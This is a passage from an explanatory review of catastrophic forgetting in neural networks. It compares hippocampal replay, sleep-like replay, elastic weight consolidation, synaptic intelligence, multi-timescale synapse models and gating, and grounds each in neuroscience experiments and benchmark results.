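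Protecting weights can make it harder for a network to learn new tasks. In Wang and colleagues' version of elastic weight consolidation, a weight's importance adds up over tasks. Suppose each old task holds a weight in place as strongly as the new task pulls on it. The weight can move half of the way to the new task's preferred value after one old task, but only about 5% of the way after 20. The network then learns little from the new task, although it remembers the old ones well, even if all its units still work.

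A learner therefore needs more protection if its accuracy is low on old tasks, but may need more forgetting if its accuracy is low on new ones. Doing well on both requires identifying the units that old tasks still depend on. Recent activity cannot show which units these are, so the learner needs some record of the old tasks, such as an importance estimate for each weight or a few old examples.

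## Does replay, as seen in the mammalian hippocampus, protect old memories?

The simplest record of an old task is a sample of its data, which a learner can use for replay. Many researchers see replay as the machine counterpart of how cells in a sleeping mammal's hippocampus repeat patterns of activity from earlier in the day. The hippocampus is a structure deep in each side of the brain, and people who lose it can hardly form new memories of facts and events.

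### Two learning systems

In 1957, William Scoville and Brenda Milner described HM, a patient who had lost large parts of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides through surgery. HM's intellect and memories of the distant past were intact, but HM could not retain new events and had lost memories of the weeks and months before the operation. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out to explain this pattern in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. Damage to the hippocampus may do a memory little harm if it happens long enough after the experience, so the memory must gradually come to depend on something other than the hippocampus. This shift can take 15 years or more.

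According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and later reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each reinstatement changes the cortical synapses only a little, and old memories depend on the sum of these changes. The cortex learns slowly because it has to find structure that many experiences share, and large changes for one experience would disrupt what it has learned from the others.

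McClelland and colleagues illustrated this with a network already trained on some facts about plants and animals, to which they added the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. Trained on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, it learned more slowly but lost little. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* repeats the comparison in a newer network, which also learned categories better from mixed examples than from examples presented in blocks, because the blocks caused catastrophic forgetting.

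### What animals replay

In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from many hippocampal cells at once in rats. Cells that fired together while a rat explored a space tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards. Later recordings showed that the cells also fire in the same order as before, but faster. In 2007, Daoyun Ji and Wilson reported coordinated replay in the visual cortex.

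Most replay occurs during brief bursts of hippocampal activity, which researchers can interrupt with electrical pulses. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues found that rats whose bursts were interrupted after training learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same pulses outside these bursts. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, cites an experiment in which disrupting the replay of particular groups of cells led to a selective memory deficit. Conversely, *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (González, Sokolov and colleagues, 2020) cites several experiments that improved memory by strengthening the slow rhythms of sleep or by presenting cues that trigger replay.

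These experiments show that replay helps a recent memory last, but not that it protects older memories from the recent one, which is what a continual learner needs. If the hippocampus replayed only new experiences, the cortex would get blocked training, like the network trained only on penguins. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, a 2026 model of human memory, forgetting happens because consolidating new memories interferes with those already in the cortex. For replay to protect old memories, it has to include them too, and it is less clear where they would come from.

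Researchers also disagree about what replay is for. According to *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning*, rats replay routes forwards and in reverse, and sometimes replay shortcuts they have never taken. Those shortcuts can't be recordings of past experience, so replay may also help an animal plan or build a map. It is also uncertain how the hippocampus and cortex divide the work of memory. One theory holds that old memories eventually become independent of the hippocampus, while another holds that each recall creates a new trace involving both regions. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* places a fast and a slow learning system inside the hippocampus itself. In one mouse experiment it reviews, blocking a single hippocampal pathway impaired learning from one trial but spared gradual learning.

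### Three ways to give a network replay

In a network, replay usually adds a second term to the error that training reduces. After $N$ tasks, including the new one,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}L_{\text{new}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)L_{\text{replay}}.$$

If the replayed examples are a fair sample of all the old tasks, this is on average the quantity that joint training minimises. Replay therefore works because it restores the signal about old tasks that sequential training lacks, which has nothing to do with brains. In the two-input unit that forgot task A, repeating A once after each full lesson on B would halve the remaining error on A every round.

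The most direct version of replay stores real examples in a buffer. A common way to fill a buffer of $K$ places is reservoir sampling. Once the buffer is full, the $t$-th example replaces a random stored one with probability $K/t$. This gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, without requiring the length of the stream in advance.

The second version, generative replay, trains a generator alongside the classifier instead of storing examples. Before each new task, the generator produces imitations of old inputs and the old classifier labels them. Both networks then train on a mixture of imitations and new data. The third version, internal replay, generates the activity of a middle layer rather than a full image.

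The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues included all three, with similar networks throughout. These are the final class-incremental accuracies.

| Method | What it keeps | Split MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | Nothing | 19.9% | 7.7% |
| Generative replay of images | A generator | 90.4% | 9.7% |
| Brain-inspired replay | A generator, of internal features for CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 25.8% |
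| Learning without forgetting | The old network | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| Buffer replay | 100 images per class | 88.8% | 37.6% |
| Generative classifier | A small generator per class | 93.8% | 46.8% |
| Joint training | All the data | 98.2% | 49.8% |

Replaying whole generated images works for digits but hardly at all for photographs. Internal replay does much better on photographs, but so does learning without forgetting, which has no generator. It records how the old network responds to the new task's images and trains the network to keep responding that way. The two methods were 0.2 points apart on CIFAR-100, so the generated memories gave no measurable advantage there, although they made an enormous difference on the digits.

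The generative classifier learns a separate model of each class's features and assigns an image to the class whose model fits it best. It uses a generator but no replay, and it came within three points of joint training. Like the FlyModel, it never changes what it has stored about an old class. Buffer replay also did well, but it stored a large share of the training data, 10,000 of the 50,000 photographs.

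### Brain-inspired replay, step by step

Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, started from a generator called a variational autoencoder. One half compresses an input into 100 numbers, and the other half reconstructs the input from them. Feeding random numbers into the second half produces new examples. They then made five changes, the first four with a biological motive:

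1. **Replay through feedback.** The generator becomes part of the classifier, because the hippocampus sits at the top of the cortex's processing hierarchy. Backward connections from the top layers produce the replay.
2. **Conditional replay.** Each class has its own region in the space of 100 numbers, so the network can choose which class to recall.
3. **Gating.** A different random set of units is silent for each class while the network generates examples.
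4. **Internal replay.** The network generates middle-layer activity, since the brain probably does not replay memories all the way down to the retina.
5. **Distillation.** Each replayed example carries the old network's probabilities for all classes instead of a single label.

On CIFAR-100, internal replay made the largest difference, and the changes together improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Replay through feedback, the change with the clearest basis in anatomy, was the only one whose removal did not substantially lower accuracy. Its main benefit is removing the need for a separate generator. Adding synaptic intelligence, which protects important weights, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 34.4%, and removing replay through feedback from this combination lowered it to 33.4%.

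Internal replay works only if the layers below it stay nearly fixed, because otherwise the replayed activity no longer matches what those layers produce. The researchers therefore trained these layers on CIFAR-10 first and froze them. Every method used the same frozen layers, so the comparison was fair. However, this form of replay protects only the later part of a network.

Their experiments on digits also showed that a little replay can be enough. With a single replayed example for every 128 new ones, generative replay still beat every method without replay in the class-incremental setting. Shrinking the generator's layers to ten units made its digits very poor, but accuracy fell only moderately. One likely reason is that keeping an ability is easier than learning it. When the researchers reset the network before each task, so that it had to relearn everything from replay, a few poor examples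 were no longer enough. The weighting in the formula probably helps too, because by the fifth task replay accounts for 80% of the total error, however few examples it contains.

In *Teaching AI to Remember*, Kim (2025) tested internal replay again on CIFAR-100. Internal replay improved retention, especially when combined with synaptic intelligence, but that combination also had the lowest accuracy just after learning each task. Some of the apparent reduction in forgetting therefore came from learning less. Kim also suggests that internal replay makes the representations of different classes overlap more, but the evidence is weak, because a measure of how well the classes separate was close to zero with or without it.

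### Replay in simulated sleep

A network whose weights still contain traces of old tasks might be able to replay them without a buffer or a generator. González and colleagues tested this in a detailed simulation of the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The simulated cortex first learned to activate groups of cells in one order. Learning the reverse order with the same cells then damaged the first memory. During simulated sleep, with no input, both sequences reappeared spontaneously and became stronger, and different synapses came to serve each one. The cortex itself is therefore one possible source of the old memories that are replayed. But this worked only if sleep began before new learning had completely erased the old sequence.

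Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, turned the idea into an algorithm that runs after ordinary training on each task:

1. Make every unit either fire or stay silent, and rescale the weights so that enough units fire.
2. Feed the network random noise in which each pixel is on as often as its average brightness in all past images would suggest.
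3. Whenever a unit fires, strengthen its connections from units that also fired and weaken those from silent units.
4. After many rounds, restore the normal units and continue training or testing.

The only record of old data is the average brightness of each pixel, and the size of this record does not grow with the number of tasks. The results below are for class-incremental learning, with five tasks of two classes each.

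| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Sleep | 48.5% | 41.7% | 44.6% |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 77.0% | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| Replay of 0.75% of old data | 79.9% | 55.2% | 39.4% |
| The same replay, with sleep | 86.5% | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| Joint training | 98.0% | 87.9% | 72.4% |

Sleep recovered a good deal of accuracy that seemed lost, which fits the old finding that forgotten sums are quick to relearn. But on MNIST, a buffer of at most 450 images did better by 31 points. So did orthogonal weight modification, which stores no examples and allows only weight changes that leave responses to old inputs unchanged. Combining sleep with a small buffer is more promising, particularly on CIFAR-10, where it gained 19 points over the buffer alone. Sleep also raised the MNIST accuracy of iCaRL, the method that averages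 stored examples, from 65.5% to 78.1% with 100 stored images, but made no difference with 2,000.

In the simplest test network, sleep weakened the input that old images gave to the newest outputs, which had been the most active even for those images. It did not strengthen the old task's outputs. Some of the recovery may therefore come from removing a bias towards recent classes, and rebalancing the outputs directly would be a useful control.

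Saighi and Rozenberg (2025), in *Autonomous retrieval for continuous learning in associative memory networks*, found a more orderly way for a network to search its own memory. Their network stores patterns as stable states, and its activity settles into one of them from a neutral starting point. The network then applies some inhibition to the units active in that pattern, returns to neutral, and tends to settle into a different pattern next time. After recovering all its patterns, it trains on them together with the new one. This works while the network holds few memories. Near its limit, it mostly settles into false memories, and rehearsing those would presumably make things worse.

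### Hybrids, and a hippocampus that does not replay

Other designs borrow more of the hippocampus's structure. *HiCL* (Kapoor, Mackey and colleagues, 2025) passes inputs through a layer modelled on the brain's grid cells, which help animals keep track of position, and then through a sparse code that separates similar patterns. It stores the results in a memory that can complete a pattern from part of it. The system also protects important weights and replays selected memories. It achieved nearly the best results of its time with less computation, but it has so many parts that it is hard to tell from its overall performance what the hippocampal ones contribute. *A survey and perspective on neuromorphic continual learning systems* describes an earlier hybrid that paired a trained feature extractor, acting as the cortex, with a fast-learning network, acting as the hippocampus. The hybrid reached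 93% on classes that the extractor had not trained on, although training the extractor required labels known in advance.

The strongest recent result drops replay altogether. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, build on the idea that the hippocampus holds an index of where memories lie in the cortex. After each task, their method, DeltaHippo, reads through that task's own data once more and records which directions the inputs to each layer tend to take. While the network learns the next task, each recorded direction can change only by a factor of

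$$\frac{f}{f + \mu\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is how strongly earlier inputs used that direction, $\mu$ grows with the amount of earlier experience and $f$ is a noise level. If $\mu\lambda$ is nine times $f$, learning in that direction proceeds at a tenth of its normal size.

Kim and Choi tested DeltaHippo on TACRED, where a model classifies 40 kinds of relation, such as a person's city of birth, split into eight tasks. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, ended at 35.1% with plain training, 52.6% with the better of two generative replay methods and 71.6% with DeltaHippo. When they rotated the recorded directions but kept the amount of protection the same, performance on every earlier task collapsed. The content of the index therefore matters, and slower learning alone would not have helped.

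This weakens the 2020 suggestion by van de Ven and colleagues that class-incremental learning might require replay. DeltaHippo also beat two buffer methods in all of Kim and Choi's comparisons with them, which covered image networks and text encoders but not language models that generate text. It is closer to established methods that protect old input directions than one would expect from its name. One essential part is purely technical: DeltaHippo applies its limits both before and after the Adam training method, because Adam rescales every step and so partly undoes the protection. Applying the limits only before Adam lowered its score by 9.4 points, and only after Adam by 15.2.

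### Does the fly replay its memories?

Flies have no hippocampus, but their mushroom body contains a loop of connections that helps form long-term memories. *Informing generative replay for continual learning with long-term memory formation* (2022) suggests that this loop performs generative replay by recreating sparse Kenyon cell patterns from earlier learning. In a model based on this idea, a long-term memory phase improved class-incremental performance on CIFAR-100 by 20% and brought it within 2% of a version trained on all classes together.

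The biological evidence is much weaker. It consists of synapse-level wiring that is consistent with the hypothesis, which can show that signals could travel around the loop but not that they carry old odour patterns. Experiments could test the model's prediction that one particular set of synapses must change with experience while long-term memories form. Recall-gated consolidation, which needs no replay, would also explain why a recurrent circuit helps lasting memories form.

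### Which details of replay matter?

The biological details are worth borrowing only if they improve on ordinary replay. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, tested many of them in one system. Their network learned Split MNIST in the class-incremental setting with a buffer of 1,000 images. It replayed small batches while it continued to learn, to imitate "local sleep", in which parts of an awake brain briefly fall silent. These are some of the variations they tried.

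| When the network replays | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alongside every new batch | 91.6% |
| Alongside every second batch | 91.2% |
| When idle units have built up enough use, about a third as often | 88.6% |
| In a separate "night" after each pass through a task | 88.5% |
| In bursts at fixed times, an eighth as often | 80.5% |
| When the network's error is surprisingly high | 18.8% |

Frequent small doses of replay worked best. They used about twice as many replayed examples as the nights, but a version that replayed roughly as many as the nights did still reached 91.1%. The surprise rule failed because the error never crossed its threshold, so the network never replayed anything. In the first-row system, a separate night added only 0.8 points. With nightly replay, accuracy on old tasks also fell by 38 points after a change of task, a dip known as the stability gap, and stayed low for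 most of the day. With continuous replay, the dip was 1.5 points.

Two further features imitate local sleep more closely. The first keeps units that have just fired inactive during the next batch. The second lets replay change only synapses that the current input does not use. Accuracy was 85.4% with neither feature, 91.5% with the first alone, 88.0% with the second alone, and 91.6% with both. The second therefore added almost nothing to final accuracy once the first was in place, though it did make the network's current answers steadier.

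Silencing the recent units completely worked better than halving their activity, which gave 89.9%. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a 2026 mouse experiment by Driessen and colleagues, in which alternating activity and silence in the awake cortex relieved the local need for sleep, while a steady reduction in firing did not. The similarity does not show that the two effects have the same cause.

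The full system still only matched DER++, a standard buffer method that also stores the network's old outputs, at 91.5%. When DER++ replayed on the same schedule, it led by 1.5 points after five passes through each task but trailed by 1.6 after only one. Buffer size had a much larger effect. Raising it from 200 to 5,000 images improved ordinary replay from 68.5% to 95.2%. A large enough buffer can even replace the rest of the data stream, as in GDumb, a baseline that trains only on its stored examples.

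Which old examples a network replays can also matter. According to UC Irvine's *Solving Algorithm ‘Amnesia’ Reveals Clues to How We Learn* (2022), Rajat Saxena, Justin Shobe and McNaughton found that a network could avoid forgetting by replaying a much smaller set of old items, mainly ones similar to the new material. New learning interferes most with those items.

The hippocampus replays sequences, but engineers designed the best-known game-playing networks to replay experiences at random, because consecutive moments are so alike that training on them in order is unstable. Machine replay also rarely recombines memories, as hippocampal replay seems to do. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) criticises research on sleep-inspired methods for testing only whether they prevent forgetting. It cites a language-model experiment in which removing a "dreaming" phase cut accuracy on newly learned facts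 from 46.2% to 36.2%. A model that had learned nothing new scored 31.9%. This result supports a role for recombination in learning, but it doesn't show whether recombination protects old memories.

### What replay costs

Replay needs less computation than retraining from scratch. If every task is the same size, retraining on everything after each of 100 tasks takes 5,050 task-sized rounds of training, while replaying one old example for every new one takes 199. But as tasks accumulate, each old one gets a smaller share of the replay. The replay schedule also affects running time. Zhang and colleagues' unoptimised program took 8.8 minutes with continuous replay, 1.4 with replay at night and 1.0 with no replay. DeltaHippo's training steps take 25–33% longer than ordinary ones.

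Storage is a minor problem for small images, since 10,000 CIFAR photographs take up about 31 megabytes. It is more serious for systems that learn by trial and error. According to *ARROW* (2026), continual learning methods that build a model of their environment often store millions of complex observations. A million uncompressed colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels would take up about 12 gigabytes.

Privacy can rule out a buffer of any size, for instance if a hospital is not allowed to keep the scans it used for training. Generative replay avoids storing the originals, but a generator that imitates its training data too closely could still reveal some of it. The sleep algorithm keeps only average pixel values, and DeltaHippo keeps summary statistics, including averages for each class, so both reveal much less than a buffer of real examples would.

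## Can synapses and dendrites shield what was learned earlier?

A learner that keeps no old examples can instead protect the connections that hold its old knowledge. Neuroscientists have looked for such protection in the mammalian cortex, mostly by watching dendritic spines. These are tiny bumps on dendrites, the branches where a nerve cell receives its input, and they carry most of the cortex's excitatory synapses. A spine tends to grow when its synapse strengthens and shrink when it weakens, so researchers can see under a microscope where learning has changed the connections.

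### Spines that last, and spines that researchers erased

Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, trained mice to stay on a rotating rod that gradually sped up. Within two days, these mice grew more new spines in the motor cortex than mice that ran a similar distance on a slow rod. More than three quarters of the new spines disappeared over the next two weeks. A mouse's skill on day 7 correlated strongly (0.93) with how many spines from the first two days were still there, but not with the total number of new spines. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* describes a similar experiment in which mice learned to reach for food. About half of the new spines stabilised over eight days, and mice that kept more of them performed better.

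The title's claim about lifelong memories rests on much less data. Two of 42 new spines in the motor cortex lasted three months, and two of 50 in a touch area lasted five months. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to such counts and estimated that about 0.8% of new spines have an average lifetime of six years or more, about twice as long as a mouse lives. The evidence for stability is better for spines that were already there. Mice that trained at one month old still had the skill at four months, although about 30% of their early spines had gone.

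Spine stability also depends on the brain region. Neuroscience News' *Synapses Last as Long as the Memories They Hold* reports that spines in the mouse hippocampus last only weeks, about as long as mice remember single events. That fits the theory that the hippocampus holds memories temporarily and the cortex for longer.

In *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015), Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tested whether a skill depends on particular spines by shrinking those spines and leaving the rest. They attached a light-sensitive form of Rac1, the protein that erodes memories in flies, to parts that carry it to recently strengthened spines, which then shrank under blue light. Mice that had learned to balance on the rod lost the skill when the spines strengthened by that learning were shrunk, but kept it when the shrunken spines came from a different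 task in the same patch of cortex.

According to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, the light disrupted the skill when applied immediately or one day after training, but not two days after. The researchers think that the spines carrying the protein on the second day had strengthened spontaneously and had little to do with the training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about where an older skill is stored.

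*Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes mice that learned to walk along a beam after learning a rod task. The two tasks used many of the same neurons, but more than half of the spines that strengthened during beam learning had not strengthened during rod learning. When the mice relearned the rod task after light had erased that learning, the same spines tended to strengthen as before. Two skills can therefore share neurons and still depend largely on different synapses. These results do not show that the cortex actively shields the first set of synapses while learning the second skill, as the machine-learning methods do.

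### Elastic weight consolidation, derived

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. It treats learning as a question of probability: given the data so far, which weights $\theta$ are plausible? If the data for tasks A and B are independent once the weights are known, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B).$$

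The first term on the right is the ordinary training objective for task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything the learner needs from task A. If the learner could store that term exactly, it could discard the data for task A and still reach the same answer as joint training.

It can't, because $p(\theta \mid A)$ is a complicated function of millions of weights. EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*$, the weights at the end of task A, with a separate width for each weight. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so the network minimises

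$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on task A respond to a small change in that weight. In effect, a spring ties each weight to its old value, and $F_i$ sets the spring's stiffness.

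The two-input unit from the start shows what this achieves and where it fails. Task A was to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B was to output 0 for (1, 0). For this unit, $F_i$ is the average square of input $i$.

Suppose the unit learns B first. Its weights stay at (0, 0), and the importances are (1, 0) because B never uses the second input. Plain training on A then moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), which spoils B. EWC instead minimises

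$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w_1^2,$$

and the minimum is (0, 1) for any positive $\lambda$. The unit solves both tasks.

Now suppose it learns A first. The weights are then (0.5, 0.5), and both importances are 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training on B changes the weights to (0.25, 0.5), so the output is 0.75 for A instead of 1, and 0.25 for B instead of 0. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the error on A and increases the error on B, but the two errors always add up to 0.5.

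The weights (0, 1) would still solve both tasks, but EWC cannot find them when the tasks are learned in this order. Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 1, so one can fall if the other rises. EWC misses this relationship because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so using it would change the penalty to $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$ and move the minimum back to (0, 1). But the matrix would need a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

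### The original results, and a second method

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on a series of tasks in which a network had to recognise MNIST digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, with a different shuffle for each task. A network trained with EWC learned the series with only a modest rise in error. When they instead used a penalty that held all weights equally firmly, the network had difficulty learning new tasks, so it is essential to EWC that some weights are held more firmly than others.

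They then trained a game-playing network on ten Atari games, returning to each game from time to time. Without EWC, the network was never good at more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several, although it did not perform as well as ten separate networks. The system inferred which game it was playing, and giving it the correct label helped only modestly. But the network also had a small set of parameters for each game, so EWC was not the only thing keeping the games separate.

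When Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their method, EWC, they found that adding noise only to weights that the Fisher information had marked as unimportant still harmed performance. They concluded that EWC underestimates how uncertain its importance estimates are.

Synaptic intelligence, which Friedemann Zenke, Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli also published in 2017, uses the same kind of penalty but measures importance during training. As Lässig, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, it divides each weight's share of the fall in error by the square of the distance the weight has moved. If the error is a quadratic bowl with curvature $F$, a weight that moves a distance $d$ to the bottom reduces the error by $\frac{1}{2}Fd^2$, so its importance is $F/2$. In this case, the importance values from the two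 methods differ only by a constant factor.

### Why the penalty fails when classes arrive over time

Van de Ven and colleagues found that EWC hardly helps in class-incremental tests. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) trace this to the shared output layer. For each training image, a standard classifier raises the output for the correct class and lowers every other output in proportion to the probability the network gives it. While the network trains on new classes, an old class is never the correct answer, so nearly every step lowers its output a little.

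The penalty could oppose this on average, but its pull is the same for every image, whereas the harm varies from image to image. De Haan and colleagues tested this in a network small enough that they could calculate the full Fisher matrix. Even with the full matrix, the error over all classes fell and then rose as training on the new task continued.

A second problem is that EWC protects an old task less as the network learns that task better. EWC protects each weight in proportion to its Fisher information. For an output that gives probability $p$ to one of two classes, this is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Bricken and colleagues' adjustment to the outputs counters this weakening, and their much better score for EWC suggests that some of the failure comes from how researchers apply the method.

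### Protecting activity as well as weights

De Haan and colleagues propose a different remedy, called Equilibrium Fisher Control. It keeps EWC's importances but lets them act on the network's activity before any weight changes:

1. After each task, store every weight's value and its Fisher importance, as EWC does.
2. For each new training image, calculate a preservation signal for every unit. It is large if the image strongly uses incoming weights that mattered before and have since moved.
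3. Add a learning signal that pushes the units' activity towards the correct answer. Both signals multiply the unit's normal activity, so learning has to work against preservation.
4. Let the activity settle, then change the weights so that a smaller push will be enough next time.

The approach treats the learning signal as a cost to minimise, hence "control minimisation". Changes that would disturb old knowledge need a larger push, so the network favours others. According to the theory, the resulting weight change is roughly

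$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\,\tilde{F}_A^{-1}\,\nabla L_B,$$

where $\tilde{F}_A$ approximates the full Fisher matrix, including the pairs that EWC ignores. In the two-input unit, the gradient for B points along (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Task A is sensitive only to changes along (1, 1). Suppressing that part leaves movement along (1, −1), which takes the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1).

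In the small test network, the method increased the old task's error about as much as a penalty with the full matrix did, although it stored only the diagonal. These are the class-incremental results on the larger benchmarks:

| Method | Split MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.3% | 19.6% | 3.8% |
| EWC | 19.8% | 20.9% | 4.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 19.7% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
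| Equilibrium Fisher Control | 51.4% | 50.2% | 8.8% |
| Replay with 200 stored images (DER++) | 71.1% | 62.3% | 10.5% |
| Joint training | 98.2% | 92.2% | 60.0% |

On the first two datasets, the new method closes about 40% of the gap between plain and joint training, while EWC closes almost none. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it closes only 9%. Its scores vary between runs, with standard deviations of 5 and 7 points on the two smaller datasets, and storing 200 images still gives better scores on every dataset. Bricken and colleagues' 65% for adjusted EWC is higher than the 50.2% here, but the two scores are hard to compare because their network had 100 times as many hidden units.

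The method is slow because the activity has to settle at every training step, and de Haan and colleagues say that it does not scale well to larger networks. As in EWC, the stored importances also become outdated as the weights change.

The algorithm's design follows the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex, which receive sensory input on dendrites near the cell body and signals from higher areas on a distant tuft. Input to the tuft can multiply the cell's response, and the algorithm combines its two signals in a similar way. If the cortex works like the algorithm, neurons that encode an old task should be harder to modulate while the animal learns a new one. Researchers could test this by imaging the same neurons over several tasks.

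### Was it the neuroscience or the mathematics?

*Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* says that findings about dendrites inspired both EWC and synaptic intelligence. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did cite the work on lasting spines and on erasing them with light. Those findings make it plausible that a brain could retain a skill by keeping some synapses stable.

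The findings on dendritic spines do not show which synapses to protect or how firmly to hold them, and EWC depends on that choice. EWC makes it using Bayes' rule and a Gaussian approximation, neither of which requires knowledge of spines. Experiments also suggest that the quality of the approximation matters. Holding all weights equally firmly works badly, and in the small network of de Haan and colleagues, a more accurate Fisher matrix reduced forgetting of the old task.

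EWC is also awkward as a biological model because it stops at the end of each task to calculate importances from that task's data. Synaptic intelligence is more plausible on this point, because each synapse could in principle track its own contribution as it learns, if it receives an error gradient. So neuroscience gave researchers a good reason to try protecting synapses, but the protection works almost entirely because of the mathematics.

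### Synapses with several internal speeds

Another line of work based the algorithm itself on the biology of synapses. A real synapse contains many interacting molecules, some of which change within seconds and others over days, whereas a weight in an ordinary network is a single number.

Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed the cascade model in 2005. Each synapse is either weak or strong, and has a series of hidden states at each strength. A single lesson can easily flip a synapse in the first state between weak and strong. Lessons that agree with its current strength can move it deeper into the series, where flips become rarer, for example half as likely at each level. Synapses in the first state therefore learn quickly, while those with a consistent history resist change.

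Marcus Benna and Fusi replaced the hidden states with a chain of continuous variables in 2016. One can picture a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker, $u_1$, is the strength that the rest of the network sees, and learning adds or removes liquid only there. The beakers get wider along the row and the tubes narrower, so the later levels change more and more slowly:

$$C_k\frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1}(u_{k-1} - u_k) - g_k(u_k - u_{k+1}).$$

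$C_k$ is the width of beaker $k$, and $g_k$ is the width of the tube to the next one. Liquid flows in both directions, so the slow variables also pull the visible strength back towards its old value.

Three connected beakers have widths 1, 2 and 4. Long training on one task has filled each to a level of 1, so together they hold 7 units of liquid. Brief training on a new task then empties the first beaker. The remaining 6 units spread across all three, and the level recovers to 6/7, or about 0.86, whereas an ordinary weight would stay at 0. If the new training continues for long enough, it drains the other beakers too, and the synapse takes on the new value.

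When a network stores a long series of unrelated memories, the clarity of each memory starts at roughly $\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ synapses in each of these models and then falls with the memory's age $t$. It falls exponentially in fast two-state synapses, but more slowly in the cascade model (roughly as $1/t$) and the Benna–Fusi model (roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$). The memory is lost when its clarity falls to about 1. The table gives approximate lifetimes, counted in later memories and ignoring constant factors.

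| Synapse | A million synapses | 100 million synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, half of them change at each lesson | 10 | 13 |
| Cascade | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Benna–Fusi chain | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Two-state synapses that change very rarely can also reach a lifetime of about $\sqrt{N}$, but then even a new memory is barely clearer than noise. The chain avoids this trade-off with few variables. If each one is four times as slow as the one before, eleven variables cover a millionfold range of speeds.

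In 2018, Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath gave such synapses to agents that learn by trial and error. The agents alternated between two simple tasks and retained more of each than agents with ordinary weights. The synapses also reduced the need for a replay buffer within a single task, where an agent's experience changes as its behaviour improves. The method has a clear advantage over EWC because it works without information about when a task begins or ends.

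However, two simple tasks are a much easier test than the theory's long series of memories. The theory also assumes that memories are random and unrelated, while real tasks tend to push some weights in the same direction repeatedly. Each weight also needs a whole chain of numbers, which takes more storage.

### Giving each task its own units

The methods described so far let every task use the whole network. Gating instead switches off part of the network depending on context, so that different tasks change different weights. Flesch and colleagues describe a similar pattern in recordings from monkeys that sorted the same animal pictures in two different ways. In the prefrontal cortex, 29% of the neurons became active during only one of the sorting tasks, and 2% during both.

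Nicolas Masse, Gregory Grant and David Freedman tested a simple artificial version of gating in 2018. For each task, they silenced a fixed, random 80% of the hidden units. They trained the network on 100 scrambled-digit tasks in a row. Average accuracy at the end was roughly 61% with gating alone, roughly 82% with synaptic intelligence alone, and about 95% with both.

The combination may work so well because few tasks use any given connection between hidden layers. With 20% of units active, each unit takes part in about 20 of the 100 tasks, so later tasks still overwrite earlier ones. But a connection between two hidden layers matters only when the units at both ends are active, which happens in 4% of tasks. Synaptic intelligence then has to reconcile about four tasks at each of these connections instead of 100.

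The gate requires the current task's identity as an input during both training and testing, which is a lot of help and rules out class-incremental tests.

### Giving each task its own dendrites

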